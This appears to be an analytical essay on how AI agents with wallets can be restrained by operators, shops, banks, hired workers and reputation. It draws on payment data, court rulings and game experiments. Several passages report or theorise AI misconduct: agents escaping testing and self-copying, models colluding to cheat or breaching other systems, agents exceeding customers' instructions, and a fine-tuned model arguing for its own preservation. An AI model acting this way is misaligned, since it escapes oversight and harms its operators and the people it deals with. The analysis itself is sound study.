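Companies that sell wallets and payment tools for agents often claim that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's misconceptions in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey first published in June. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, which a system has if it acts on what it perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, which it has if other people cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent, and the operator can still switch off the servers.

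The wallet automates payment, so the program can pay without waiting for a person to approve. This doesn't require a blockchain, since programs already use ordinary financial systems. Allen and colleagues grant that blockchains have one real advantage, which is that no intermediary decides whose payments to let through.

The same survey warns about what it calls unstoppable autonomous agents, which are similar to the self-sovereign agents of Qu and colleagues. Somebody might release one deliberately, or a customer-service agent might escape its test environment and copy itself to other machines, perhaps with its own wallet. Allen and colleagues treat detecting and shutting down such agents on decentralised infrastructure as an open research problem.

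The two positions are compatible. A wallet alone leaves the host in full control of the agent. But an agent running on many hosts has to pay all of them, and a wallet lets it keep paying after its sponsor stops. So a wallet matters most for agents that can already copy themselves.

Financial regulators have mostly placed their checks where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so an agent that receives cryptocurrency and spends it on compute never has to go through them. Allen and colleagues add that it is unclear whom regulators could take action against if no human directs the agent's transactions.

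### What the payment counts show

Most of the public evidence on agents' spending comes from x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When a program requests something from a website, such as a set of market prices, the server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The program signs an authorisation, and a third party called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the blockchain fee. The buyer needs no account. Payment is nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin (a token tied to the dollar) issued by the company Circle.

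Tiny payments failed on the early web because people did not want to decide whether each page was worth two cents. Programs can decide much faster, and their operators can set a spending policy once. So agents could plausibly be the first large group of buyers to pay this way.

AI agents already seem to make many small payments. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, up from a total of about 1,500 in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026). Over 87 per cent were for less than ten cents. The largest category of purchase was language-model use, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

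TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, reached a very different conclusion. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) explains that x402 does not require an AI agent. An ordinary script that fetches the same file every hour leaves the same record as an agent would. TRM started with $52.7 million in payments, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half.

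TRM then applied two tests to the remainder. The loose test counted as an agent any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6 per cent of the remaining value (about $150,000) under the strict test and 7.5 per cent (about $1.9 million) under the loose test. Hodge admits that both tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same service at the same price.

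Ling and colleagues traced where the money went after the payments and found that 21 per cent of payments on Base were fictitious, with the money moving in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within a cluster of linked addresses. These might belong to one company moving its own funds, which can be legitimate but is not evidence of customers. Because the facilitator pays the fee, an operator can inflate the payment count at almost no cost. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that an earlier Chainalysis count showed a sharp rise in payments around the launch of a single token. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower total after its own adjustments.

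| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Value that may come from genuine agents or outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not stated for Base | No estimate |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | About $0.15 to 1.9 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 to 20.3 million |
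| Visa | x402, from May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | No estimate |

The counts show roughly the same number of payments but differ on how many came from agents buying something from somebody else. TRM and Ling's group have the better evidence on this, because they looked at who paid whom. The wide ranges are justified, since nothing on a blockchain marks a payer as an AI system. On TRM's figures, the agents it could identify moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which would not support many independent agents.

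Developers fund these agents' wallets, and Chainalysis's data suggest that most of the agents rely on repeated deposits. Around 90 per cent of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. A developer who sees misconduct can stop the deposits, and the agent will have to stop buying once its balance runs out, which could happen within hours if the balance is small.

Outsiders are much less able to notice an agent's payments. Hodge observes that anyone can leave an agent's address out of the public registers, and that no person reviews a payment before it goes through. Controls designed for people also work badly for agents, because agents' payments fall below nearly every threshold that financial firms use to flag large payments and are far more numerous than any human customer's.

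### Cards, caps and self-held keys

How an agent holds money determines who can take it away. The table applies the deterrence condition to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of being caught and cut off (p) | Share replaceable elsewhere (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Card or account in the operator's name | High, because the issuer knows the customer, keeps records and can block payments | Low for the agent, which cannot open another account in its own name; higher for an operator with several cards |
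| Wallet with a spending cap | Little changed, though a blocked payment may alert the operator | Unchanged; the cap mainly reduces G, the gain from a single defection |
| Permission to spend that the operator can revoke | Higher, because the operator can act as soon as it notices something | Low, unless the agent has money elsewhere |
| Keys that only the agent holds | Low, because no name is attached and no operator can block a payment | High, because a new address costs nothing |

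Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.8 and s is 0.1 for an agent with its operator's card, and that p is 0.1 and s is 0.9 for an agent with its own keys. If the relationship's future is worth 190, as in the earlier examples, the threat of a cut-off deters the agent with the card from taking gains of up to about 137, and the agent with its own keys from taking gains of up to about 2.

Cards restrain agents better than wallets do, but their fees are too high for much of what agents buy. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, puts the minimum card fee at 30 cents, several times the price of a typical x402 purchase. Agents that buy data a few cents at a time will therefore tend to use wallets, where misconduct is harder to trace. Newer payment standards are designed to keep some of the advantages of cards. Google's AP2, for example, can be used to verify that a user authorised what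 the agent bought, so that a bad purchase can be traced to a person.

A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent limited to ten cents at a time could still spend $43,200 a day by paying five times a second. Allen and colleagues suggest combining caps with limits on the number of payments, and with circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly accelerates. Such limits matter more for blockchain payments than for card payments because blockchain payments are final, and a seller's bad reputation comes too late to help a buyer who has already paid.

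An operator could instead approve every payment, but this quickly costs more than it saves. An approval that takes ten seconds of a $30-an-hour worker's time costs about eight cents. In May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, wallet approval steps still prevented agents from making small payments by themselves. Operators who want the savings will remove those steps. Gong advises operators to widen what agents may do only as far as the operators can still limit it, monitor it and answer for it.

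An agent that holds USDC depends on Circle, which issues it, even if the agent has its own keys. Circle can freeze the tokens, and Allen and colleagues report that it does so in response to sanctions requests, although nobody can disable the wallet itself, as Qu and colleagues say. TRM found that 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value were in USDC, and almost every seller asks for it. An agent could hold another cryptocurrency, but it would have fewer places to spend it, and the price might drop by a tenth in a day. However, Circle first has to learn which address to freeze, and an agent that divides its money among a thousand addresses will lose little when Circle finds one.

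Caps and revocable permissions also control only the money in the wallet they apply to. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide income among an agent's copies. All the copies can share one wallet, which the developer can empty. Each copy can instead have its own wallet and pay the developer a share of any surplus, or keep everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the first two at first, because they receive money under those arrangements. A developer who relies on a shared wallet must also make sure that customers pay into it, because an agent that can give customers a payment address can give them one the developer has never seen.

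## Customers, suppliers and hired people

An agent that can pay its host still needs customers to buy its work, shops and websites to let it in, and people to run the errands that software cannot. Any of them can refuse to deal with the agent after hearing of its misconduct, as a grocer might stop serving a swindler. A host can stop the agent by itself, but these others can restrain it only if many of them refuse.

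An agent will lose business for cheating only if the people it cheats recognise it, remember what it did and tell others, who then turn it away. In a small community, recognising a neighbour and remembering what they did takes little effort, because their face stays familiar. With an agent, somebody has to build one system to identify it and another to record what it did.

### Recognising an agent

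A website usually learns what kind of program is visiting from the user-agent string, a line of text that the program sends with each request and can falsify. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed on its site, but Perplexity let its users keep using it there. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts that Perplexity got round Amazon's block by not sending a string that identified the assistant. Browsers, privacy tools and testing programs also leave out identifying strings every day, so a shop can't treat a missing name as proof of dishonesty.

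Amazon has made a similar complaint about Muse, a personal agent that Meta released on 8 September 2026. It says Muse does not identify itself as an AI agent while it browses. Daodu (2026) points out in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that a website also can't tell which user an agent represents, or whether that user approved the purchase. Meta says users approve every transaction, but they do this inside Muse, where Amazon cannot see it.

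Even with an accurate label, a shop that receives a fraudulent order would have to work out whether the customer asked for it, the agent misunderstood, or the model tends to do this. Because many customers use the same product, blocking only that customer's account would let a faulty model keep shopping through the others, while blocking Muse entirely would turn away customers who did nothing wrong.

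### What a record is worth

The shop may recognise the agent and keep a record of what it did, but software agents are easy to duplicate (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Their report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, lists difficulty in forming commitments, trust and reputation among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. This difficulty can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, whether between AI systems or between an AI system and a person.

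An operator who can easily create and discard agents may start one in the morning and delete it that night. A customer then has no record to check and no reason to think the agent expects future business that it could lose by cheating. Giving newcomers worse terms, as Wolitzky describes for sellers who can easily adopt new pseudonyms, protects the customer but also penalizes honest new agents for what dishonest ones do.

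An agent's record could be more informative than a person's in one respect. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions behave much more alike than two employees of the same firm, so a complaint about one copy is evidence about all of them. But the operator can replace the model or rewrite the instructions overnight and keep the name, and the record then describes a system that no longer exists. A customer might do better to test the agent directly. Hammond and colleagues mention mutual simulation and transparency as directions for research, and a buyer could rehearse a deal with a copy a hundred times before signing, which is impossible with a human contractor. The rehearsal is useful only if the agent can't tell it from the real negotiation.

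Waiting periods also become much less effective. In the earlier example of the swindler who moves from one victim to the next, a three-round wait before each new victim made cheating earn less than honesty. A human swindler has to sit through the wait, but an operator can register a second name while the first is still cheating, so one name's wait overlaps with another's work and cheating earns more than honesty again. A deposit for each name, lost on discovery, does not have this weakness. The swindle earned 11 over nine rounds in which honesty would have earned 9, so any deposit over 2 makes honesty the better choice however many names are running.

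### Telling the others

A shop run by an agent can serve far more people than a village grocer, so it may lose less when one customer stops buying. Suppose an agent makes a profit of $50,000 a year from 10,000 customers, or $5 from each, and the discount factor δ is 0.9 per year. Losing one customer permanently then costs it 0.9 × $5/0.1 = $45 in discounted future profit. If the agent can cheat a customer out of $50, it gains even when every victim notices and never comes back. A village shop that made the same profit from 100 regulars would lose $4,500 for each one who left.

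Swindling becomes less profitable for the agent once victims warn others. If each victim puts off just one other customer, the agent loses $90, more than the $50 it gains from the swindle. Large human businesses are in the same position, which is why their customers rely on reviews and consumer groups. Unlike them, an agent can reopen the same shop under a new name the next day, at almost no cost and without its old reviews.

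AI agents might be good at passing on reputations. They can check a long record before every purchase, which few people bother to do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which artificial agents that cooperate selectively with well-reputed individuals can trigger large-scale cooperation. The models are simple, give the artificial agents fixed rules, and usually assume that these agents act independently. Han and colleagues warn that real agents may act together because one company owns them or they serve the same interest group.

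Coordination of that kind could make the records unreliable. A thousand copies can praise one another as easily as warn one another, and a sales history is not much harder to fake than a review. If a seller counted the closed-loop payments that Ling's group found as purchases by satisfied customers, its record would look excellent.

An agent that people no longer trust could still sell data or computing services to other agents that do not check its history. For now it would earn little this way, because the agents that TRM Labs could identify spend very little. These sales would matter more if agents came to do much of the buying, and then a lot would depend on whether operators had told their agents to check whom they were dealing with.

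### How people treat machine partners

People may also treat a machine worse than a person who has behaved in the same way. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma online. Each player saw a label giving the partner's gender and whether the partner was a human or an AI bot. Players cooperated with 52 per cent of partners labelled human and 49 per cent of partners labelled AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.138), and the true gap could be anything from about one point in the AI's favour to seven points against it.

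The players' reasons differed more clearly. Someone who defects may fear that the partner will defect, or may expect the partner to cooperate and want to take advantage. Among players who defected against a human, 29.5 per cent expected cooperation and exploited it, compared with 40.6 per cent of those who defected against an AI. That is about 14 in 100 of all encounters with humans and 21 in 100 with AI. So people didn't find the machines less trustworthy, but they seem to have felt freer to take advantage of them.

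Other research has found a larger gap. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review studies of the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. Several of these studies also found that people felt less guilty about exploiting a machine. The review concludes that AI doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, and it gives several reasons why results vary. Yasseri also worked on the 2024 paper, so the review is not an independent assessment of that paper's result.

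Disclosure affects how much people cooperate with bots. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a person or a bot, and the experimenters told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to the others. The bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but only when the partners did not know they were bots. The way a bot is presented also matters. Bazazi and colleagues gave their bots a gender, which may have led players to treat them more like people and so narrowed the gap in cooperation between the two. The gender label made far more difference than whether the partner was a bot or a person. Players cooperated with 58.6 per cent of partners labelled female and 39.7 per cent of those labelled male.

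According to the review, Makovi and colleagues (2025) found that rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. McKee and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred artificial partners that seemed warm and competent, beyond what the partners' measured performance could explain, and that this affected whether they chose to continue with them. The penalty for being a machine is therefore likely to be largest in a single anonymous encounter with a partner openly labelled as one, and smaller where people like the partner's manner or someone can punish a cheat. None of these experiments involved large sums, or an agent that could choose whether to reveal that it was a machine.

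The threat of losing its good standing deters a machine only if people treat honest machines better than dishonest ones. If people exploit a machine that has behaved well, it has less to lose by behaving badly. The 2019 result also gives operators a reason to hide that their agents are machines, and if they do, nobody can trace the agents' conduct.

### Shops and banks that turn agents away

Enough large companies refused agents in 2026 to show that refusal is practical. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and when Meta declined, Amazon blocked the agent in September. Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Customers who send Muse to the site now see a notice that the agent is not authorised. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google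 and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon's complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but the company has another motive. It earned $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue, from advertising to people who browse its pages, and an agent that shops for them does not look at advertisements. Amazon has not offered to admit every agent that identifies itself. Its spokesman told Forbes that agents should operate openly and respect a company's decision about whether to take part. Amazon therefore refuses an agent that has shopped honestly for a year just as it refuses one that misused a customer's password, and good conduct does not help an agent get back in.

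JPMorgan Chase restricts outside AI agents based on how they get access. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let just any outside agent in. A spokesperson said the bank blocks outside agents it detects using customers' login details (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). The bank still supports sharing data through open-banking providers, which customers can authorise to pass on their information. That leaves an agent's developer a legitimate way in, and so a reason to use it.

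The rest of the spokesperson's statement depends on the condition "when we detect". Other American banks have also detected agents in customers' accounts or attempting transactions that the banks' policies forbid, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Axios reported that some of these agents may have gone beyond what customers asked for, though Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks very much like the customer, and the banks' reports leave out any agents that nobody noticed.

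Refusal also works only on agents that ask for access, because a notice on a website does not stop an agent from breaking in. Hong cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations together and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

In August the German bank Scalable Capital began letting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok analyse customers' portfolios and place trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. These restrictions limit G, the gain from a single defection, much as a spending cap does, and they work even if nobody remembers how an assistant behaved.

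How much a refusal hinders an agent also depends on the alternatives. Someone whose agent can't use Amazon can buy the same kettle from another shop, perhaps at a higher price, but someone whose agent can't get into a JPMorgan account has no substitute, because the money is in that account. Either way, the customer loses convenience and the agent's developer loses business. Whether the agent itself loses anything is a separate question.

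### What a court said about access

Amazon also sued to keep Perplexity's assistant out, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. A district court granted an injunction on 9 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to AI agents like Perplexity's. In September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place.

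Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user had accessed the site with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The court was also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the worry that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

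The ruling is narrower than it sounds in headlines. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court judged Amazon's chances of winning and did not decide the case. It left open claims for breach of contract, such as a breach of the site's terms of use, and for other civil wrongs. The court also said the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the site directly. Muse may be such an agent, since TechSpot reports that it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where the customer's login details are also stored. The reasoning that protected Perplexity therefore might not protect Meta.

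Hacking law may not help a shop that wants to refuse agents, which leaves it to detect them itself or sue over its terms. The ruling also treats the act as the user's. Users can decide not to send the assistant to a shop, but they can't retrain it, and many will not know which pages it visits. Perplexity can change how the assistant behaves, but the hacking claim will probably not reach the company.

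### People who work for agents

AI agents still need people for some physical work. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and hire people through an API (an interface for programs). A third party holds the payment until the job is finished. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. It now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task*, which suggests hiring someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event. Demand is much smaller than supply. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) calls the marketplace's success symbolic so far and shows a person hired through it in Budapest, holding a sign that says an AI hired them.

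With that many people looking for work, an agent refused by one person can ask another, so a single refusal does little to stop it. It matters more whether the person has any reason to refuse. Aguirre's chemists could turn down a would-be poisoner because they could tell from the job what it was for. A worker asked to photograph a shopfront can't tell whether the photograph is for an insurer, a rival chain or a burglar, and an honest worker would accept all three jobs on the same terms. Knowing that the employer is an AI does not help, since the worker in Budapest knew that and still could not have said what the sign was meant to achieve.

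A hired person can therefore restrain an agent only when the purpose of the job is visible. The marketplace sees more than any worker because it can compare all the jobs an account posts. It could also require each job to name a responsible person and state a purpose. An agent might lie about the purpose, but the lie would at least be on record next to a name. However, marketplaces earn money from completed jobs, so they have mixed motives, like any supplier that profits from a questionable customer.

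The chain of instructions also makes it harder to say who is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads out when a person instructs an AI agent and the agent hires a worker. It suggests analyzing this arrangement under agency law, the rules on people who act on behalf of others. Both the person who instructs the AI agent and the AI agent itself might then count as agents in the legal sense, each delegating tasks down the chain. The worker may know what was done without knowing its purpose, which the person at the top may know without knowing how the task was carried out.

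Delegating work to AI agents can also remove a restraint on the people who delegate it. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which dishonesty became easier when people delegated to a machine, because the machine carried out instructions that a human might have refused. A manager who wanted to falsify the books once needed a clerk to alter them, and some clerks would refuse. If an obedient agent does the clerk's job, the manager no longer faces that possibility.

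### Names that are hard to replace

Most of these failures happen because an agent can easily get a new name. Companies have begun to build identifiers that are harder to get. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Sierra, as quoted by Hong, says it covers how an agent identifies itself, obtains the customer's permission and works with a company. It would let shops recognize agents whose developers adopt it, but those are probably not the agents that shops worry about most.

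Proof, an identity-verification company in Boston, has gone further with a protocol called x401. Daodu explains that a website can use it to require an agent to show whom it represents, with an identity checked against a government document and a biometric signature, before the site approves a transaction. An agent can generate a thousand wallet addresses in a second, but it can't create verified people to go with them. If a shop banned the person behind a dishonest agent, the ban would also cover any new agent working for that person.

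A record of conduct could then build up under a name worth keeping. It would have to include bad outcomes as well as sales, and reach other shops as gossip reaches the rest of a camp. Identification alone provides neither. It also reduces honest users' privacy, because a purchase they could once make with cash would require a passport check. Small purchases will probably escape the check, as they escape card payments, because the trouble isn't worth it for something like a two-cent file.

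| Measure | What it tells or gives the counterparty | Who bears the loss after misconduct | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The program's name, if honest | Nobody in particular | Send a false string or none |
| Personal Agent Protocol | That an agent is acting, and for which customer | The developer and the customer | Not adopt it |
| x401 | A verified person behind the agent | That person | Deal with sites that do not ask, or borrow a person |
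| Deposit for each name | Money to draw on | Whoever paid the deposit | Deal with sites that require none |
| Legal liability | A party to sue | The operator, developer or user | Act for somebody whom nobody can find |

All of these measures except the user-agent string put the loss on a person or a company. Only the loss of a deposit could fall on the agent itself, if it had saved the money and wanted to keep it.

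### Restraint by way of the operator

Putting the loss on the operator can effectively restrain an agent, because an operator has more to lose than any of its agents and can change how they all behave. In the earlier example, an agent that kept $5 a day had a future worth $95, which would not deter a theft of $100. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 such agents under one verified name. If shops would stop dealing with all of them after one agent's theft, the operator has $95,000 at stake and would be foolish to allow the theft.

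But the operator decides how closely to monitor its agents, not whether each theft happens. Suppose that close monitoring would cost $500 a day, and that without it there is a 1 in 200 chance each day that some agent steals and costs the operator its whole business, worth $95,000. The expected loss is $475 a day, so a calculating operator would not monitor closely. If the law also made it pay the victims' losses, say $20,000, the expected loss would rise to $575 a day and monitoring would be worth the cost. These invented figures show how liability can matter even to an operator that already has a reputation to protect. Shops remove most of the pressure to monitor if they refuse only the guilty account and keep serving the other 999 agents.

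Counterparties can then restrain an agent only through its operator. They have to trace the harm to the operator and penalize it, and the operator has to notice what its agents do and be able to correct them. A threat to the operator therefore can't work faster than the operator's monitoring. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to protect its reputation but still took weeks to notice that its models were colluding to cheat.

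There is little law on who should pay. EFF, the digital-rights group that filed a brief on Perplexity's side, quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for such agents. The court avoided most of the difficulty by treating the assistant as a tool, a description that fits a program sent to buy toilet paper better than it fits the models that escaped from testing in the summer. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not break the hacking law when their models got into other companies' systems, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Hammond and colleagues list diffuse accountability among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems. When a developer, an operator, a user and a marketplace are all involved, each can blame the others.

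Civil liability does not always require intent, so a rule like the one Aguirre proposes could fill part of this gap. But damages won't deter an operator that will never pay them because it has hidden its identity, moved abroad or run out of funds, and a self-sovereign agent has no operator to sue. In those cases, counterparties would have to refuse to deal with the agent itself. If most of them required a verified person behind it, the agent would have to find someone willing to lend their name and answer for what it did, and that person would have a lot to lose.

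## What an agent stands to lose

Someone who lends an agent their name can lose savings, a professional licence or their freedom. The agent may have nothing comparable to lose. The deterrence condition assumes that an actor values the relationship it would lose, which is a safe assumption about people but an uncertain one about software.

### Requirement and motive

People get hungry when they miss meals and usually feel ashamed when their neighbours shun them. An agent needs compute only in the sense that it stops without it, as a lamp does without electricity. Whoever supplies the compute can stop the agent, but the threat of doing so changes what the agent does beforehand only if the agent has a motive to keep going. Without that motive, v is zero, however reliably others catch the agent and however few alternatives it has.

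An agent can have a motive to avoid being stopped without feeling anything. If someone tells it to book a conference venue and it plans well, it will treat being stopped as a setback, because it could no longer make the booking. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 prediction that systems with almost any objective would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) applies this idea to recent models. If developers train a system to pursue goals, then give it tools and enough knowledge of its situation, it may act as though it wants to survive without any inner will to continue.

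An agent that cares only about its task has reason to avoid shutdown only if shutdown makes the task less likely to succeed. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of booking a venue honestly and a 95 per cent chance if it lies undetected about the number of guests, but a 20 per cent risk that its operator will catch the lie and shut it down before it can book anything. If nobody would take over the task, lying gives a 76 per cent chance of a booking, so honesty is better. If the operator would start a replacement that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, lying gives a 92 per cent chance and becomes the better choice. Employees dislike being easy to replace, but a capable replacement removes most of such an agent's reason to fear dismissal.

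Training can also directly give a model a motive to preserve itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. An AI auditor then talked to the model in 36 scenarios for up to eight turns each, and a separate judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one conversation, the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident. The model instead recommended keeping itself available during a system migration, because it had built up knowledge of the problem. The judge gave this an 8 because the model clearly advocated for itself but did not refuse or deceive.

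Developers can also create a motive by accident. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* mentions that when researchers trained models to claim to be conscious, the models also developed preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring.

### Short lives, no memory and many copies

Many agents run for one task and then end, so their δ is far lower than most people's. Once the venue is booked, an agent with no other goal loses nothing by being shut down, but it also gains nothing by cheating. An agent that has picked up a second goal may gain a lot by cheating and have very little future to lose.

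An agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't remember a punishment, but it can still respond to a threat. Someone who knew they would later forget a year in prison would still rather not spend it there. The agent only has to know the rule when it acts and care about what happens afterwards. Lack of memory weakens restraint mainly because the agent accumulates nothing it could lose, such as half-finished projects or familiar customers. A fresh session is nearly as good as the old one, so v is small.

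Copies make it unclear whose loss counts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and suggests counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, and each copy's future work is worth 190, as in the earlier examples. The loss then depends on what the copies care about:

| What each copy cares about | Loss to it if the operator stops one copy | Loss to it if the operator stops every copy |
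|---|---|---|
| Its own running | 190 if it is the one stopped, otherwise 0 | 190 |
| The work of the whole group, which other copies can take over | Close to 0 | 190,000 |
| Nothing beyond its current answer | 0 | 0 |

A threat to stop the guilty copy deters only copies that care whether they keep running. Threatening to stop the whole group is a far stronger deterrent to copies that share a goal, but carrying out the threat is expensive for the operator and also stops 999 copies that did nothing wrong.

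If an AI agent has nothing to lose, people bear the whole loss. A dismissed bookkeeper loses a salary, but if an operator stops a bookkeeping agent halfway through the accounts, the operator pays to run the work again and the customer receives the accounts late.

Some developers have promised to preserve the weights of retired models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* notes that such promises treat preservation as a matter of the model's welfare. If a model values its continuation, the promise makes retirement a smaller loss, so the model has less reason to resist retirement, but retirement is also a weaker punishment.

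### Repeated games with language models

Researchers can test whether the prospect of future rounds affects how models play by giving them a repeated prisoner's dilemma and varying how long it is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten simple programmed strategies and two language models. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. Before each move, the prompt stated the chance that the match would end after that round.

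| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter defection only if δ is at least 0.5. Gemini behaved as the theory predicts, and at δ = 0.25 its copies increased from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative as δ fell, and none of its copies remained by the third phase. In one explanation it mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, but it still cooperated to build trust.

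Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models were reasoning rather than reciting what they had read. Gemini's play did change with a number in its prompt, but textbooks on the game advise defecting when few rounds are likely to remain, so Gemini could have been reciting that advice. The experimenters also ran each condition only once. Whether Gemini reasoned or recited, the result does not show that it had a stake in the outcome, because the experimenters supplied the motive by telling each model to maximise its score. The tournaments tested whether a model could act sensibly on a given v and δ.

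Other experiments suggest that most models hardly respond to δ. *CoopEval* (2026) found that models' cooperation in repeated games did not depend on the chance of another round. When players could see one another's reputations, cooperation was, if anything, higher when the game was likely to end soon. Models responded much more to the past, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models cooperated at high rates whatever the reward or the chance of another round. By contrast, in the human experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation was about three times as high when the future was valuable enough to sustain it.

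High cooperation can therefore be misleading. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that hadn't been told when a game would end cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. If a partner cooperates whether or not it expects future business, the prospect of losing that business isn't what restrains it. If it starts to cheat, offering it more future business may not help.

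### Shared resources

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests restraint in groups. Several agents share one renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses, the lake holds up to 100 units and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. Each round, the agents choose their catch at the same time, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. The lake collapses if it falls below 5 units.

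Five agents can each catch 10 units a round without depleting the lake, which gives each of them 120 over the game. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more, so even a selfish agent should want to avoid that.

Most groups of models nevertheless ruined the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. It cites a 2025 experiment in which agents did better when they explicitly considered the future. The models in the original failures are now old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* also cites evidence that better reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, so newer models may fail too.

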